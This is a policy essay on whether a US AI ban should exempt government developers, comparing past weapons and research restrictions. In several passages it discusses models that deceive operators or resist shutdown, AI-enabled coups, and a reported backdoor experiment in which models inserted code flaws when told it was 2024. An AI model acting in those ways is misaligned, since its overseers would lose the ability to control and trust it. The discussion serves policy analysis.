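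### A treaty without inspectors

The Biological Weapons Convention, which took effect in March 1975, turned the American policy into an international rule. Its members promise "never in any circumstances" to develop, produce or keep germs or toxins in types or quantities that have no peaceful justification. They also promise not to have weapons or equipment designed to use germs "for hostile purposes or in armed conflict".

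The treaty has no inspectors. A country that suspects another of cheating can complain to the UN Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto. Paxton and Yassif observe that it is very hard to know what countries are doing or why, because there is no monitoring and so much biology is useful for both peace and war.

The Soviet Union joined the Biological Weapons Convention and then expanded its biological weapons programme. In the 1970s it set up Biopreparat, a supposedly civilian organisation that came to employ tens of thousands of people. Anthrax escaped from a military plant in the city of Sverdlovsk in April 1979 and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat, and some Western scientists found that plausible. Western governments began to understand the size of the programme only after Vladimir Pasechnik, who ran one of Biopreparat's institutes, defected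 to Britain in 1989. Russian President Boris Yeltsin acknowledged the programme in 1992.

The treaty probably did not cause this expansion, since the Soviet Union already had a programme. But it let Soviet leaders take credit for a ban while they broke it, with little risk of anyone proving it. Ken Alibek, a former deputy head of Biopreparat, later wrote that he and his colleagues had assumed the Americans were cheating too. If he was right about his colleagues, more openness at American laboratories might have removed one of their justifications, though probably not the leadership's reasons for wanting the weapons.

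### Clear Vision, Bacchus and Jefferson

On 4 September 2001 the *New York Times* revealed that the United States had been running three secret projects on germ weapons. The government said all three were lawful because their purpose was defensive.

In Project Clear Vision, the CIA hired the research contractor Battelle to build a copy of a small Soviet germ bomb and test it filled with harmless bacteria. In Project Bacchus, the Pentagon tested whether terrorists could set up an anthrax factory without any government noticing. That project also made only harmless bacteria. In Project Jefferson, the Defense Intelligence Agency planned to reproduce a modified anthrax strain that Russian scientists had described, to see whether the American vaccine worked against it.

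Clear Vision has the weakest legal defence. Enemark points out in *United States biodefense, international law, and the problem of intent* that the treaty's rule on germs has an exception for protective purposes, but its rule on weapons and equipment does not. Under the second rule, an object's design matters, whatever its owner plans to do with it. A rifle is designed to fire bullets, he writes, even if someone uses it to stir paint. James Leonard, who led the American negotiators, agreed that the treaty was never meant to let countries build delivery devices for defence.

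Government lawyers had disagreed about this before the tests. Some thought the bomb was lawful if nobody intended to attack with it, while other officials thought a bomb was by definition a weapon. The American criminal statute may have encouraged the first group, because its exception for protective purposes covers delivery systems as well as germs. But Congress can't release the country from a promise to other countries by writing a looser statute, and Clear Vision probably broke the treaty.

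Enemark calls the legality of Bacchus "at best questionable" because the factory might count as equipment designed for hostile use. This argument is less persuasive because the Pentagon used commercial equipment, and Enemark's own reasoning about the rifle judges equipment by the purpose its manufacturers designed it for. He considers Jefferson the easiest to defend because it involved a tiny quantity of a known threat and aimed to test a vaccine. He also warns that nearly everything public about the three projects comes from the same three journalists.

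The projects avoided most of the checks that might have settled these questions in advance. Tucker explains in *Biological Threat Assessment* that a 1975 White House memorandum had allowed studies of the country's vulnerability to germ weapons, but not the creation of new germs or new ways to turn them into weapons. In the late 1990s the Pentagon and the intelligence agencies went beyond those limits without telling Congress. The National Security Council's staff were not fully aware of some of the work.

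The United States also left the projects out of the annual declarations that treaty members make to reassure one another. Tucker argues that if Iran had run the same projects in secret, Washington would almost certainly have accused it of breaking the treaty. A few weeks before the newspaper report, President George W. Bush's administration had rejected a draft agreement to add inspections to the treaty, partly because visits might expose classified research done under the exception for defence.

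The attacks of 11 September came a week after the article, and then someone posted anthrax to journalists and senators, killing five people. The FBI concluded in 2010 that the culprit was Bruce Ivins, a scientist at the Army's defensive laboratory at Fort Detrick, who had killed himself in 2008 before prosecutors charged him. A National Academy of Sciences panel later found that the scientific evidence alone could not prove where the anthrax came from. If the FBI was right, the deadliest germ attack in modern American history came from a government laboratory meant to defend against germ weapons.

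Nixon's decision still did some good, since no evidence has emerged that the United States resumed producing germ weapons. The problem was the permission to study attacks, which the government interpreted in secret and more broadly over time. An AI ban that exempted "defensive research" would invite the same problem, especially if the agency that wanted to do the research also decided what counted as defensive.

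### The embryo rider

A ban on public funding restrains the government and leaves private laboratories free, which is almost the reverse of the Atomic Energy Act. In January 1996 Congress added a rider to the budget of the Department of Health and Human Services, which includes the NIH. The rider bars the department from paying for the creation of human embryos for research, or for research that destroys them. Congress has renewed it every year since. It doesn't restrict companies, charities or state governments, and the department checks its own grants.

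The most important discovery in the field came less than three years later, in November 1998, when James Thomson of the University of Wisconsin announced that he had obtained stem cells from human embryos. Geron, a California company, had helped pay for the work in return for commercial rights. Thomson did it in a separate laboratory so that he used no federally funded equipment. This is clear evidence that the rider moved research to private money, though the scientist and the university stayed the same.

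In 1999 the department's lawyers advised that the rider barred the department from paying anyone to destroy embryos, but not from funding research on stem cells that others had already obtained from embryos. A trial judge disagreed in 2010 and briefly halted the funding, but an appeals court accepted the department's reading by 2–1 in 2011.

An AI rider could have the same gap. If Congress barred agencies only from spending money to train a forbidden model, an agency could still buy access to one that a company had trained. To close the gap, the rider would have to cover buying and using such models as well as training them.

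The best evidence that research moved abroad concerns a later policy. In August 2001 President Bush limited federal funding to stem cells that already existed. In *Growing Stem Cells* (2012), the economists Jeffrey Furman, Fiona Murray and Scott Stern compared American stem-cell papers with papers in another new field, and estimated that American output fell 35 to 40 per cent below what they would otherwise have expected. The drop was temporary and mostly in the first two years, and the recovery came from elite universities and from Americans who worked with foreign partners. This suggests that some work probably moved abroad. Their method relies on published papers, so it would miss research that companies did not publish.

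States also replaced some of the money. In 2004 California's voters approved $3 billion for stem-cell research, much more than the NIH was spending on embryonic stem cells at the time.

Since 2015, a related rider has stopped federal drug regulators from considering trials that would make inheritable changes to embryos. In 2016 John Zhang, a New York fertility doctor, announced the birth of a boy with DNA from three people. Zhang had transferred the embryo to the mother in Mexico, where he said there were no rules. The patient and doctor clearly went abroad to avoid an American restriction, but one case doesn't show how often this happens.

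### The pause on gain-of-function research

Gain-of-function experiments give a germ new or stronger abilities. The most controversial ones could make a virus deadlier or help it spread between people. In October 2014, after several accidents at federal laboratories, the White House paused new federal funding for such experiments on influenza and on the viruses that cause SARS and MERS. It asked privately funded scientists to stop voluntarily.

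An agency could make an exception if a project was urgently necessary for public health or national security. The pause initially stopped 21 projects, and the NIH later exempted 10 of them.

After the pause ended in December 2017, a panel at the health department was to review the riskiest proposals before the government funded them. The department did not name the panel's members, and the panel reviewed only three projects in its first five years. The public learned from *Science* magazine in 2019 that the panel had approved two bird flu projects, one in Wisconsin and the other in the Netherlands.

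The NIH helped pay for coronavirus research at the Wuhan Institute of Virology in China through EcoHealth Alliance, a New York non-profit. Critics of the pause often say it pushed dangerous research abroad, usually citing the Wuhan institute. But the grant doesn't show that the pause moved research abroad, because it began before the pause and the money was American.

The Wuhan grant is better evidence of a different problem, which is that the officials who judged whether the pause applied relied heavily on the organisation seeking the funding. In 2016 NIH staff asked EcoHealth whether its planned experiments fell under the pause. EcoHealth argued that they did not, and the NIH agreed. In 2021 the NIH told Congress that one experiment had made mice sicker than expected, and that EcoHealth had not reported this promptly, which EcoHealth disputed.

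Boston University provides an American example of a laboratory working outside the funding rules. In 2022 its researchers announced that they had combined two strains of the virus that causes Covid-19. NIH officials said they should have been told in advance. The university replied that it had not needed permission because no NIH grant had directly paid for the experiment.

Nobody has measured how much of this research moved to private or foreign laboratories, because privately funded laboratories have no general duty to report their experiments to the federal government. It is plausible that the pause drove research elsewhere, but the public evidence for this is a few anecdotes.

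In May 2025, President Trump issued a new order that ended federal funding for "dangerous gain-of-function research" in China, Iran and other countries he judged to have inadequate oversight. It also suspended such funding in the United States until the White House wrote a new policy. Institutions that broke the rules could lose federal research money for up to five years. The order also asked officials for a plan to control privately funded research, including any new laws needed, so his administration recognised that controlling grants wasn't enough.

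The NIH told its grantees to search their own projects for anything the order might cover. By July it had asked for dozens to be suspended, including several on tuberculosis, a disease few people had in mind when they debated engineered pandemics. The government missed its September 2025 deadline for the new policy, so scientists had to follow a suspension whose limits it had not yet explained. The Sanders-Casar bill could cause similar confusion, because its pause would also begin before anyone had written the detailed rules.

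### The four histories side by side

| Technology | What the rule forbids | Who is exempt | Who checks the government | What went wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons | Developing, making or possessing them | One agency, and the Pentagon if the President directs | The agency, with an advisory board for defence sites | Contamination, secrecy and a board that the agency can ignore |
| Biological weapons | Developing, making or keeping them | Defensive and other peaceful research | Officials in the same government | A huge Soviet programme, and secret American projects of doubtful legality |
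| Human embryos | Spending health-department money on research that creates or destroys them | Anyone with other money | The department that makes the grants | Private money paid for the main discovery |
| Gain-of-function research | Spending federal money on certain experiments | Anyone with other money, and projects that officials approve | The agencies that make the grants | Unclear limits, many exceptions and no record of private work |

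In all four cases the government mainly checked its own compliance. None of the rules had the outside inspectors that might have made it work, so it is hard to say which was best designed. The cases provide clearer evidence for stronger inspection than for any particular choice about whom to exempt.

### Where AI differs

In 1946 the federal government owned every American atomic bomb and the plants that made the material for them, so the Atomic Energy Act's ban on private bombs took nothing from any company. In AI, companies lead and the government is their customer. If Congress copied the Act, it would have to stop the leading developers and leave the technology to an agency that is behind them. The agency would then want to hire their engineers or take over their models, so the ban might create a much larger government programme than the one it exempted.

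A ban on public funding would have even less effect on AI than on stem cells. Academic biologists depend on the NIH for much of their income, so losing its money slowed them. The leading AI companies can raise many times more from investors than the Pentagon pays them. Such a ban could keep government laboratories from training forbidden models, but it wouldn't stop the companies.

AI models are also much easier to copy than bombs. Nuclear inspectors can weigh uranium and notice when some is missing, but a thief who copies a model leaves the original in place. Germs are a closer comparison, because a stolen sample can grow. Tucker thought an insider could smuggle one out of a laboratory in a small vial with little chance of getting caught. If the FBI was right about Ivins, a trusted insider did that. A government laboratory that holds a forbidden model should worry at least as much about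 its own staff as about foreign hackers.

Training a large model is easier to detect than growing germs, because it takes thousands of specialised chips and a great deal of electricity for months, whereas a germ laboratory can look like a vaccine factory. The Soviet bioweapons programme therefore makes hiding a large training run look easier than it would be, though it is a better guide to whether a country could hide a model it had already trained.

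The hardest difference for drafters to handle is that soldiers and civilians can use the same AI model. Congress could ban private atomic bombs without affecting medicine or industry because the bombs have no civilian use. Biologists share germs and methods with weapons makers, but an inspector can at least look for bombs or suspicious quantities. Inspectors have no similar sign to look for in a trained model, because one copy is enough for either military or civilian work.

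## The case for one rule for public and private developers

If an inspector can't tell a military AI model from a civilian one, the simplest rule is to forbid both. Supporters of a uniform rule, which covers public and private developers on the same terms, also have five arguments that don't depend on that difficulty or on one another. An uncontrollable system is dangerous whoever owns it. An exempt programme would hire the researchers and take over the chips that the ban's authors wanted to idle. Rival countries wouldn't believe in a ban that left out the armed forces. A government with the only advanced AI could use it against opponents at home. Finally, people are more willing to obey a rule if its makers also obey it.

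### What advocates of a ban say about governments

Advocates of a ban mostly campaign against companies, but those who discuss governments want to bind them too. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian non-profit, argued in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* that superintelligence built with anything like present methods would cause human extinction. In *Isn’t this handing too much power to governments?*, a page on the book's website, they say they want treaties that stop governments from building it too. They put this in a footnote, so they may have thought it too obvious to argue for.

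ControlAI, a campaign group, agrees about superintelligence but is more cautious about restricting military AI in general. Its writers Leahy and Alfour argue in *Datacenter Bans or AI Deregulation?* that no one anywhere should build superintelligence, and that a country is wise to forbid it even if others don't. Its "precursors" are the chips, techniques and existing models needed to build it, many of which armies already use. Leahy and Alfour oppose giving these up unilaterally, because a country that did so would be trusting its adversaries to follow. They prefer an agreement that takes effect only when enough countries have joined.

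The Sanders-Casar bill would pause all large training runs and forbid systems that can hack into computers, regardless of what China or other countries do. If the bill covered the Pentagon, ControlAI's reasoning would support the ban on superintelligence but count against much of the rest of the bill.

In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, another non-profit, published a one-sentence statement that tens of thousands of people have signed. It calls for "a prohibition on the development of superintelligence" until there is strong public support and "broad scientific consensus" that developers can do it safely and controllably. The sentence names no developer and makes no exception, while the preamble mentions only companies. The prohibition most naturally covers everyone, but a signatory could support exempting the army without contradicting the text.

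### Loss of control under either owner

Developers make a modern AI model by running a training process that adjusts billions or trillions of numbers, rather than by writing it line by line. Nobody can reliably read a model's goals from those numbers or choose the goals directly. This applies to government labs such as Los Alamos as well as companies such as OpenAI. The commentary accompanying *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, a draft treaty by four MIRI researchers, argues that nobody, including regulators, knows how to align advanced AI with human values.

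Critics can answer that who owns a laboratory still affects how carefully its staff work. A government laboratory doesn't have to beat a competitor to market, and it can require security clearances. Leahy and Alfour themselves complain that AI companies protect their secrets far less well than military contractors do. If they are right, a model might be safer in a government laboratory than in a company's data centre.

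Security clearances and guards mainly stop people from stealing a model, and do much less to stop the model from working against its operators. A classified project also has fewer outside critics to notice a mistake. The Energy Department's record of regulating its own nuclear sites is not encouraging either.

The critics are still right that ownership can change the odds. Suppose ten companies are trying to build superintelligence, each with an independent 2 per cent chance of losing control of it. The chance that at least one does is about 18 per cent. If a ban stopped all ten but exempted one government laboratory with half the risk of each company, the chance would fall to 1 per cent. These numbers are invented, but they illustrate how a ban with an exemption could be much better than no ban. Someone might still object to the exemption, because a 1 per cent chance of killing eight billion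 people is equivalent, on average, to 80 million deaths.

The case for holding public and private developers to one rule is much stronger for deception and resistance to shutdown than for knowledge of weapons. A model that deceives its operators or resists shutdown is a danger to any operator, because the operator could lose control of it. Some of the other traits that the Sanders-Casar bill forbids are dangerous mainly in the wrong hands. A model that helps to design nuclear weapons could give a terrorist group something new, but Los Alamos already knows how to design them.

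### How an exempt programme would grow

Few people know how to build the most capable models. MIRI researchers estimate that the leading companies employ about 5,000 technical staff, but that only hundreds of them are critical to the most advanced work. David Luan, who ran an Amazon AI laboratory, said in 2025 that he would trust fewer than 150 people with a huge computing budget. An exempt agency could hire enough of these people within months, especially if the ban had just ended their jobs.

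It could get chips just as quickly. The largest data centres have the computing power of more than 100,000 H100s, a widely used Nvidia chip. On the draft treaty's assumptions about speed, 100,000 H100s could perform the 3 × 10²⁵ operations in case A in about three and a half days, compared with 347 days on a national laboratory's computer. A company no longer allowed to train models in such a data centre would have a strong reason to lease it to the one customer that still was. Opponents of the project would have days, rather than most of a year, to ask a court to stop it.

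Defenders of an exemption might argue that a government AI programme could keep unemployed researchers from going to foreign employers, and that Congress could limit the programme's budget and staff. In 1994 the United States and other countries set up the International Science and Technology Center for a similar purpose. It paid former Soviet weapons scientists so that they wouldn't sell their skills to countries that wanted nuclear weapons.

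The comparison favours a uniform rule, though, because the centre paid scientists to do peaceful work rather than build more weapons. A government could likewise pay AI researchers to do work the ban allows, such as developing ways to inspect data centres. A budget limit would help, but it would last only as long as Congress wanted it to, and companies with idle chips would lobby to raise it.

How much an exempt programme grew would depend on how broad the exemption was. If the exemption covered contractors, most of the industry might move into the programme. Growth would be slower and easier to see if it covered only government employees working on government computers. This argument is very strong against a broad exemption and only moderately strong against a narrow one.

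### Whether rivals would believe the ban

Sanders and Casar want the United States to seek international agreements against superintelligence, so it matters whether other governments would take an American ban seriously. If Congress stopped OpenAI but exempted the U.S. military, China's leaders would have little reason to restrain the People's Liberation Army.

An exemption would also show rival governments what American officials believed about superintelligence. In *Wouldn't some nations reject a ban?*, Yudkowsky and Soares argue that countries will keep to a treaty if their leaders understand that superintelligence would kill them too. A government that exempted its own army would seem to expect an advantage from the technology, and its rivals might conclude that they should want the same advantage.

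Unequal treaties can work, however. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty lets five countries keep nuclear weapons and forbids them to all its other members, yet 191 countries have joined. But India, Pakistan and Israel never joined and built nuclear weapons, and North Korea joined, withdrew and then built them. The world has so far survived the spread of these weapons, but the MIRI researchers think a single superintelligence could be as dangerous as a large nuclear war. China is also unlikely to promise not to develop AI that another country may still develop.

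A more serious difficulty is that even if a ban covered the armed forces, rivals might not believe the military was obeying it. The Soviet Union's cheating on the Biological Weapons Convention shows that a promise about military work is unreliable without inspection. But this difficulty doesn't support an exemption, which would make inspection pointless because a huge training run at an army base would be legal.

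If an American ban exempted the Pentagon, there is perhaps a 1 in 100 chance that China would respond by limiting its own military's AI training. If the ban covered the Pentagon but nobody could verify compliance, the chance is perhaps 1 in 30. It might be 1 in 5 if the United States also offered to open its military data centres to inspectors in return for the same access in China. A credible ban must cover the armed forces, but most of its credibility would come from the inspections.

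### How the draft agreement treats armed forces

In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, MIRI researchers propose a treaty for governments that don't trust each other. It would start with the United States and China, which would together form an executive council. Each member would promise not to develop superintelligence and to stop anyone in its territory from doing so. The treaty's limits would apply to ministries and armies on the same terms as companies.

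| Subject | What governments must do | Where a military project might escape |
|---|---|---|
| Large training runs | Conduct none above 10²⁴ operations | The treaty's technical body may permit activities that its director considers safe, unless the United States or China objects |
| Medium training runs | From 10²² operations, report the code and data first, and get written approval from American and Chinese inspectors on site | Smaller runs need no approval |
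| Chips | Declare every cluster more powerful than 16 H100s, which cost about $500,000 in 2025 | Many small hidden clusters |
| Research | Neither conduct, fund nor buy prohibited research | Work on specific applications stays legal if it doesn't advance general abilities |
| Suspected sites | Admit inspectors within 24 hours, up to 20 times a year | The United States or China can veto an inspection |

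The limit on training is a tenth of the threshold for the pause in the Sanders-Casar bill, so the model in our three test cases would exceed the limit thirty times over. The draft names safety evaluations, self-driving vehicles and medical technology as activities that could get special permission, but it doesn't name defence.

The MIRI draft also doesn't let governments justify a violation by claiming a good purpose. It assumes that anyone who trains a model above the limit without permission is trying to build superintelligence, so an army that did so would be in breach even if it said the model was purely defensive. The biological-weapons treaty, by contrast, allows protective work, and American officials used that allowance to justify building a copy of a Soviet germ bomb.

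Armies could keep using the AI models they already had, though, and the permission for specific applications seems to cover a program that only recognises tanks in satellite photographs. This makes the draft less demanding for armed forces than a promise to give up military AI altogether.

The researchers accept that armies and intelligence agencies may not want their computers monitored at all. They would let sensitive sites rely more on automated checks and admit fewer foreign inspectors, but somebody would still have to verify what the chips were doing. The owner would have to switch off any chips whose use couldn't be verified. The researchers acknowledge that this special treatment could make the agreement seem unfair to other countries that didn't receive it.

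The clause on surprise inspections is the weakest for military work. The executive council must approve each inspection unanimously, and at first its only members are the United States and China, so either could block an inspection of its own bases. The inspected country must also approve the inspectors. The other country could still rely on spies, satellites and defectors, and the draft promises asylum to whistleblowers, including public officials. But a treaty meant to reassure two suspicious governments should not let either block inspections of its own sites.

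The draft has no expiry date. A country that wants to leave must give a year's notice and surrender or disable its large chip clusters. The researchers concede that neither the US nor the Chinese government is worried enough to sign it.

### What the United States and China said in autumn 2026

Presidents Trump and Xi met in Washington in late September. ABC News' *Is the world safer from AI risk after the Trump-Xi summit?* (2026) quotes Xi as saying that the two countries should ensure that AI's development "is always under human control". Taken literally, this covers how countries develop AI as well as how they use it. But Xi set no threshold, proposed no inspections and named no project that China would stop.

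The White House announced a regular dialogue with China about AI's risks and benefits and a channel for reporting serious incidents. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, noted that it was unclear what sort of incident would justify using it. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reported that the two governments also agreed to speed up work on military crisis communications. None of these measures limits what either country may build, and Trump had told reporters earlier that month that "whoever wins with AI wins".

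Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. The next day Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in a television interview that they had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions that use AI. According to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), he first said that humans should be involved in "any military decisions" that AI makes, and then that no "major military operation" should begin without a human. The second version would allow AI to begin smaller operations without a human. Udinmwen (2026), in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, reported that neither side had explained how the commitment would work.

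Both versions are limits on use. The Pentagon could train the model in case C, China could train a larger one, and both would keep the promise as long as an officer approved each attack. Bessent said competition between the two countries would not affect the agreement and American laboratories needed to keep their lead. The same week, the Commerce Department tightened restrictions on China's access to advanced chips.

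The statements are therefore weak evidence that either government would accept a uniform rule, but they show that the two governments can discuss military AI without first settling who is ahead. The MIRI researchers sketch a path to their treaty that starts with joint declarations and secure communication channels and limits training only in its third stage. The two countries have taken some of the first steps on that path.

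### Power at home

Even a government that controlled its AI perfectly could use it against the public. In *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar of Forethought, a research group, point out that anyone who seizes power today needs many people to cooperate. Soldiers can refuse to shoot, and officials can refuse to carry out orders. If AI could do their work, a leader would no longer need their cooperation.

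Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar describe three dangers. Leaders could make AI systems loyal to themselves rather than to the law. Somebody could build a secret loyalty into systems that the whole government relied on. A small group could have exclusive access to AI that was exceptionally good at tasks such as hacking, planning or designing weapons. One of their remedies is to give several independent bodies access to the most capable systems, so that no group has a monopoly. A ban that exempted only the executive branch would instead require a monopoly by law.

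Sanders and Casar's bill defines superintelligence to include AI that could overthrow or undermine the US government. In this definition, the government is the victim. A president who used AI to stay in office after losing an election might not be overthrowing the government in the bill's sense, but the country would be no better off than if someone else had used AI to overthrow the government.

Many people would still rather trust a government than a company, but that doesn't justify exempting the government, because under a uniform rule neither would have the technology. Their reasons are good arguments against exempting companies. Voters can remove a president, and judges and legislators can restrain one, but nobody elects the head of an AI company. Leahy and Alfour quote a chief executive of one such company who says AI companies themselves are among those who might use AI to seize power.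 Elections and courts would also protect the public less if the coup that Davidson and his colleagues fear had already made them irrelevant.

Opponents of any ban also object that enforcing one would make the government too powerful, since officials would track chips, monitor training runs and interview researchers. The MIRI researchers admit that a government could abuse these powers, but consider the present course worse because it could leave superintelligence in the hands of one to ten people. Yudkowsky and Soares add that banning one more technology would hardly change how much power governments have. Both replies depend on the government being barred from building the technology too. If it were exempt, it would gain both the power to monitor everyone else's computers and sole control of the most capable AI.

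Nobody has yet tried to seize power in this way, so the argument relies on a forecast of what AI will be able to do and how far ahead the government will get. A model only slightly better than the public's would not replace an army. But as methods improved, the computation needed to reach a given level of ability has historically fallen each year to about a third of the previous year's amount. If an exempt agency kept up that pace for five years while private research stood still, it would get about 240 times as much from each chip as everyone else. One agency would probably progress more slowly than a whole industry, but even a much smaller gap could matter.

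### Obeying one's own rule

The last argument is that companies and researchers will respect a ban more if the government keeps to it. There is some evidence that people's opinion of the authorities affects whether they obey the law. The psychologist Tom Tyler surveyed 1,575 people in Chicago for *Why People Obey the Law* (1990) and interviewed 804 of them again a year later. People who considered the police and courts legitimate were more likely to report obeying the law, and this belief mattered more than fear of punishment. The economist Nicolás Ajzenman found in *The Power of Example* (2021) that Mexican secondary-school students cheated more in tests after audits exposed corruption among local officials.

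But the Mexican officials had broken the law, whereas an exempt agency would be following it. People accept many exemptions of this kind. Few think they may build a nuclear bomb because the government has them, or speed because ambulances do. An AI ban would also apply mainly to a few large companies with good lawyers, whose directors would risk 20 years in prison if they broke it.

The government's example might matter more to researchers. Inspectors would rely on them to report secret projects, and a researcher who had lost her job because of the ban might be less willing to report a former colleague if the Pentagon was paying others to do the same work. This effect is plausible, but no study has tested it. The argument is the weakest of the five and would not justify a uniform rule on its own.

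### A pause and a permanent ban

The arguments for covering the government don't apply equally to the Sanders-Casar bill's permanent ban on superintelligence and its temporary pause on large training runs.

The argument about loss of control applies to both the permanent ban and the pause, but less strongly to the pause. Companies have already trained dozens of models with more than 10²⁵ operations, so one more of that size at a government laboratory would add little danger. But the pause covers models of any size above that threshold, so an exempt agency could train one a hundred times larger, which might be a system that the permanent ban forbids.

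An exempt programme would probably grow fastest during a pause, because the chips would be new, the researchers would have just stopped work, and the companies would badly need income. Under a permanent ban, the chips would wear out within several years and many researchers would find other careers, leaving fewer of both for the programme to absorb. But it would have much longer to absorb them, and Congress might find a long-established programme harder to close.

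Rivals' beliefs matter mainly for a permanent ban. The MIRI researchers estimate that an American pause might last about six months before the nearest Chinese company caught up. Congress could complete a pause of that length without any foreign government's agreement, but it couldn't prevent superintelligence for decades unless China and others stopped too.

The risk of a coup also grows with time, because an exempt government would pull further ahead of private developers each year. Respect for the rule would also become harder to maintain. Most researchers could put up with an unfair rule for six months, but a permanent ban would have to be acceptable to people who had not yet started their careers.

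A pause with no fixed end, like the one in the Sanders-Casar bill, would fall somewhere between the two. If it exempted the President's agencies, he could extend their lead over everyone else by leaving the new department unstaffed.

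## The case for exempting some government research

People who want to exempt "government research" from an AI ban may have very different work in mind. An agency might want to test dangerous models, find ways to make AI safe, defend the country against foreign AI, or build superintelligence before a rival does. Only the last of these always requires developing a forbidden system. For most of the other work, officials need access to existing models, and letting them hold a model is much less dangerous than letting them train a better one.

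### Testing dangerous models

The Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation already tests companies' models for dangerous abilities. In June 2026 President Trump's executive order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* gave the intelligence agencies a bigger part in this work. It requires officials to devise a classified test of how well models can hack. The director of the Pentagon's National Security Agency (NSA) decides how capable a model must be to count as a "covered frontier model". A company may then volunteer to give the government access to the model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners.

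Government testers need only a narrow exemption to hold and run forbidden models, and probably to alter them, because companies train the models and the government borrows them. The Sanders-Casar bill counts a model as superintelligent if someone could easily modify it to qualify, and the obvious way to check is to try modifying it. For example, testers might retrain a model so that it stops refusing dangerous requests, which a prosecutor could call "developing" a forbidden system. Drafters could allow such retraining but cap it at, say, 1 per cent of the computation used to train the original model.

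If the ban works, companies will have no new models to lend, but testers can still write a test that no present model passes, as designers of AI benchmarks often do. This is a reply to anyone who might argue for a wider exemption on the grounds that testers without new models won't know what a dangerous one looks like.

An exemption for testing would be safer with the proposed Department of Artificial Intelligence than with a security agency. The White House finalised its voluntary testing scheme in August but didn't publish it, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. The Internet Governance Project, a research group at Georgia Tech, is uneasy about security agencies reviewing technology before its release. It notes that the government classified encryption as a weapon in the 1970s, then spent decades trying to keep strong encryption from civilians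 so that it could keep spying. The NSA has a similar conflict of interest over models that hack, because it breaks into foreign computers as well as protecting American ones.

### Research on making AI safe

The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which sets policy on AI in national security, directs agencies to prioritize research on making AI reliable and controllable. It defines controllability as the ability to monitor what a system does and correct it when necessary. DARPA, the Pentagon's advanced research agency, and the National Science Foundation both fund such research.

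The best argument for letting safety researchers build stronger models is that a method that works on a weak model may fail on a strong one. A strong model might detect that researchers were testing it and behave well only during the test. The Future of Life Institute's statement calls for a prohibition on superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that developers could build it safely. Scientists who can study only weak models may never be able to agree on that, so a ban intended to be conditional could accidentally become permanent.

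Researchers have plenty to study without training anything near superintelligence. Nobody fully understands today's models, and some of the most useful experiments need only modest ones. In 2024, researchers at Anthropic and elsewhere trained models to write secure code when told the year was 2023 and to insert flaws when told it was 2024. Standard safety training failed to remove this behavior.

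The Sanders-Casar bill might outlaw that experiment, because its list of forbidden traits includes deceiving humans and applies to models of any size. Safety researchers therefore need an exemption from the list of traits more than from the limit on computation. A clause could let any laboratory, public or private, deliberately train models with those traits at little risk, provided the models are far below the pause's computation threshold.

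Some questions require stronger systems, such as whether people could control AI that was automating AI research. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) argues that researchers can't repeatedly test the later stages of that automation without risking disaster. The experiments that most need an exemption are therefore also the most reckless to permit. Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe, a safety researcher at OpenAI, seems to accept this. He endorsed the bill and said of superintelligence that "we shouldn't be playing such games", according to *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (Cappelletti, 2026).

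### Defence against foreign AI

The White House memorandum also requires the Director of National Intelligence to make foreign AI a priority for intelligence collection. The Pentagon steering committee on artificial general intelligence proposed in *Senate Bill 2604* (2025) would also assess how close adversaries are to building it and plan countermeasures. Spies and analysts can do this work without training a model.

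Protecting computers is harder without advanced AI. Trump's June order told the Treasury, the NSA and the government's cybersecurity agency to set up a clearinghouse that finds flaws in software and distributes patches. A model that finds flaws can usually exploit them too, so the Sanders-Casar bill would forbid such a model. If the ban took effect without an exemption, American defenders would have to delete their best tools while foreign attackers kept theirs. This exemption is the most urgent, and it only needs to let defenders possess and use existing models.

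Existing models won't be good enough forever if foreign ones keep improving. A better model might help less than it seems to, because, as Hendrycks and colleagues note, operators of power grids and water systems often leave known flaws unrepaired for years. Some can't shut their systems down, and others use software from a company that no longer exists. Finding more flaws wouldn't solve that problem. Still, a much stronger attacker would eventually find ways in that an old model could not detect, so there is a reasonable case for letting an agency train a better specialised model if it can show that foreign models have overtaken its own.

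### The race to build superintelligence

In September, Trump ordered agencies to replace "AI" with "SI" or "superintelligence" (Giella, 2026, *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies*), so a project's name is poor evidence of what an agency is building. He also gave his science adviser 60 days to draft a legal definition (Stanciuc, 2026, *Trump orders US agencies to call AI ‘super intelligence’*). If that definition covers all AI, a ban that used it would also forbid tools such as spam filters.

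The Genesis Mission now uses the new label "super intelligence". The Department of Energy's *Energy Department Announces New Genesis Mission Awards to Advance Super Intelligence* (2026) lists 12 large awards worth $159 million in total, including a simulation of an experimental fusion device and a database of RNA structures. The mission has 297 projects. The government compares the mission's urgency and ambition to those of the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs. But Huxiu's *美国正式启动创世纪计划* (2026), an article on a Chinese business site, explains that the mission is not an effort to train a larger chatbot, and that universities lead 168 of the first 278 projects. Scientific work like this needs no exemption from a ban on superintelligence, though a project that trained a very large model might need an exemption from the pause.

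In November 2024 the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, urged lawmakers to fund a Manhattan Project-style programme to race to artificial general intelligence. The commission described artificial general intelligence as AI that would surpass the sharpest human minds at every task, so it would count as superintelligence under the Sanders-Casar bill. The commission also wanted the executive branch to be able to sign long contracts with leading AI and data-centre companies, and the Pentagon to give the project's supplies its highest priority.

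No administration has announced such a programme. The June memorandum moved slightly towards one by ordering a plan for high-security computing centres and letting agencies develop AI internally where commercial products are unsuitable. It also promised "a decisive and enduring AI advantage" over all adversaries.

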